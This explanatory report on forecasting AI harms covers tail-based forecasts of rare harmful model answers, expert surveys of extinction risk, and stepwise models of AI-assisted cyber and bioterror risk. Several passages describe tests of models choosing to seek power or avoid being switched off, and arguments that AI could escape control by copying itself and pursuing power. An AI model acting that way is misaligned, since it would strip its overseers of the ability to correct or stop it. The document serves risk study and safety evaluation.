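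*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast rare harmful answers. A developer might test a model on 1,000 requests, see no dangerous answers and release it to people who send billions. The test misses rare failures because it records only whether each answer was acceptable. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a request it almost always refuses still has a small chance of getting a harmful answer.

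Jones and colleagues measure that chance, p, for every request in the test. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to words, without waiting for a bad answer to appear. They then convert p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests. On this line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p for the worst request by the same factor. The example below uses invented numbers and a factor of 0.75. The first two rows represent measurements, and the rest are forecasts.

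| Number of requests | −ln p for the worst request | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 10.4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 7.8 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 5.8 | 1 in 340 |

The same curve gives the chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests. That chance can be high even if no single request is likely to produce one. For example, if each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

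To test the tail method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous information and used small samples to predict the worst case in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimating the worst case is the more dangerous error, because it makes an unsafe model look safe. Across the main tests, the tail method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a lognormal curve fitted to all the requests in the sample.

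Jones and colleagues also tested the method on a different kind of failure. They gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek power or avoid being switched off. The method's forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the lognormal curve. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it does when it can act freely.

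The largest test extrapolated about a thousandfold, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. The line also depends on only ten requests, and Jones and colleagues gave no uncertainty ranges for their forecasts. A more basic problem is that the method assumes future requests will resemble those in the test. That may hold for ordinary users, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The method also forecasts only how often a model will give a harmful answer, not whether anyone will act on it or how much damage they will do.

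### Estimates for harms without precedent

No test or loss record covers human extinction, so forecasters must rely on judgement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about several extinction risks. Their median answers on AI follow.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
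| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the experts and superforecasters in the XPT forecasting tournament both thought AI and nuclear weapons were more likely than biological threats to cause a catastrophe or extinction. But the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was eight times the superforecasters'. Participants' accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to their views of long-range risks, so the tournament gave no reason to prefer either estimate.

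How forecasters ask a question can matter even more than whom they ask. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was about 5%. When it asked for odds, after giving examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of about 750,000. People who answer in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, so 1% can just mean "very unlikely", while examples with large denominators encourage people to give large ones. People who work with small probabilities may be more consistent, but a survey that uses only one format can't show whether they are.

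Forecasters can ask better questions about harms that resemble past events. In 2025 the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Over ten years, these yearly risks compound to 3% and 14%. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but another test showed that it already had.

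Researchers can score some of the beliefs behind the 1.5% estimate, even though they can't score the estimate itself on one year's events. In mid-2025 a research group called Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much access to AI helps people with laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the results. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results and one another's forecasts, participants agreed more closely about the risk of an epidemic, and most lowered their estimates slightly. They also said that the chance of an epidemic would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. Their agreement doesn't prove that they were right, but this approach is a much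 better basis for a forecast than a single question about catastrophe.

### Breaking a harm into steps

Some researchers model each step that leads to a harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with a set of attack scenarios and uses past cases and expert review to estimate how likely each step is to succeed without AI. It then estimates how much AI changes each step and combines the results. Nine cybersecurity experts helped estimate AI's effect, and AI models supplied further estimates, which one expert checked.

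The hardest part is converting test scores into probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried this for one step of a cyberattack. It showed experts the hardest task that a hypothetical AI could solve on the Cybench hacking test and asked how likely a criminal group with that AI would be to complete the step, then repeated the question with harder tasks. The experts used the IDEA procedure, in which they investigated the question, discussed it, gave estimates and pooled the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the same procedure and notes that the nuclear industry also relies on expert estimates.

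If AI raises the success rate of each step in a three-step attack by half, the attack becomes 3.4 times as likely to succeed, because the rates multiply. Errors in estimates combine in a similar way. If a model multiplies five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of two, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 when the errors are independent. If experts have overestimated AI's abilities in general, the errors all point in the same direction, and the result could be wrong by a factor of 32.

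Estimates of how much AI multiplies a risk may be more stable than estimates of the risk itself, because an error in the starting level affects the figures with and without AI alike. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI gave more people the necessary skills, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A published summary of the paper instead gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The summary's probabilities are lower by a third or more, but the risk grows six- or sevenfold in both versions.

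The estimate of expected deaths is less reliable because it depends on the probability of very large epidemics, which is uncertain. A stepwise model also leaves out any route to disaster that its designers didn't think of, which makes its total more likely to be too low.

### Is AI catastrophe risk fat-tailed?

The evidence that AI catastrophe risk has a fat tail is good for some kinds of harm and almost absent for others, though people often state the claim as fact.

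The best data are on cyberattacks, where every study described above found a tail fat enough for a few events to matter more than all the rest. AI-assisted attacks probably have fat tails too, because they exploit the same networks and kinds of flaw. Databases of AI incidents can't confirm this, because they omit many harms and few of their entries include a reliable measure of damage.

The argument by analogy is strong for epidemics, because an epidemic that someone caused with the help of AI would spread from person to person like any other. Past epidemics have an estimated α of about 0.6. A few wars also account for most war deaths, but this is weaker evidence about AI unless AI makes wars more likely or harder to stop.

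The case that humans could lose control of AI rests on argument alone. A small failure could become a huge one because an AI system can copy itself, many users depend on the same few models, and a system that seeks power might keep going until something stops it. But developers can limit what a system can access, defenders have AI too, and many failures harm only the person using the system. Forecasters can't tell from past events which of these considerations matters most.

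Even so, the tail for AI harm as a whole is probably fat, because the kind of event with the fattest tail makes up nearly all of the largest events. Suppose 99% of harmful events have a tail exponent (α) of 3 and the other 1% have an α of 0.7, with the same minimum size. The rare kind accounts for two thirds of events at least ten times the minimum size, and practically all of those at least 1,000 times the minimum. If AI contributes at all to epidemics or large cyberattacks, the tail of total AI harm will be as fat as theirs. Forecasters mainly disagree about how much AI contributes, which can't be determined from this argument.

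Experts' answers imply an even fatter tail. In the 2026 survey, the median forecasts for 2050 were a 62% chance of an event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and a 1% to 5% chance of one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as many people as 50, but the expected number of such events is only about 19 to 96 times lower. A single Pareto tail through both points would have an α between 0.18 and 0.28, far below the figure for epidemics. It seems more likely that experts have two different processes in mind, accidents and misuse for the smaller event and something like a loss of control for the larger one. In that case the distribution has two peaks, and a tail fitted to small AI accidents could not be used to forecast the largest catastrophes.

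### Which method suits which harm question

| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI incidents will databases record next year? | Separate trends for use and for harm per use | Reporting habits change |
| How many software flaws will attackers exploit next year? | The trend in disclosures, multiplied by a range of exploited shares | Evidence of exploitation arrives late |
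| How often will a model give harmful answers across many more requests? | A tail fitted to the worst requests in a small test | Attackers adapt, and nobody has checked forecasts at full scale |
| How much could cyberattacks cost an insurer? | A fitted tail, with a cap on payouts | Small changes in α have large effects, and AI may change the tail |
| How much would a new AI ability raise the chance of an attack? | A stepwise model, with experiments on individual steps | Experts may share the same error or miss a route |
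| How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Judgements from several groups, in more than one format | Nobody can score the answers, and wording can change them enormously |
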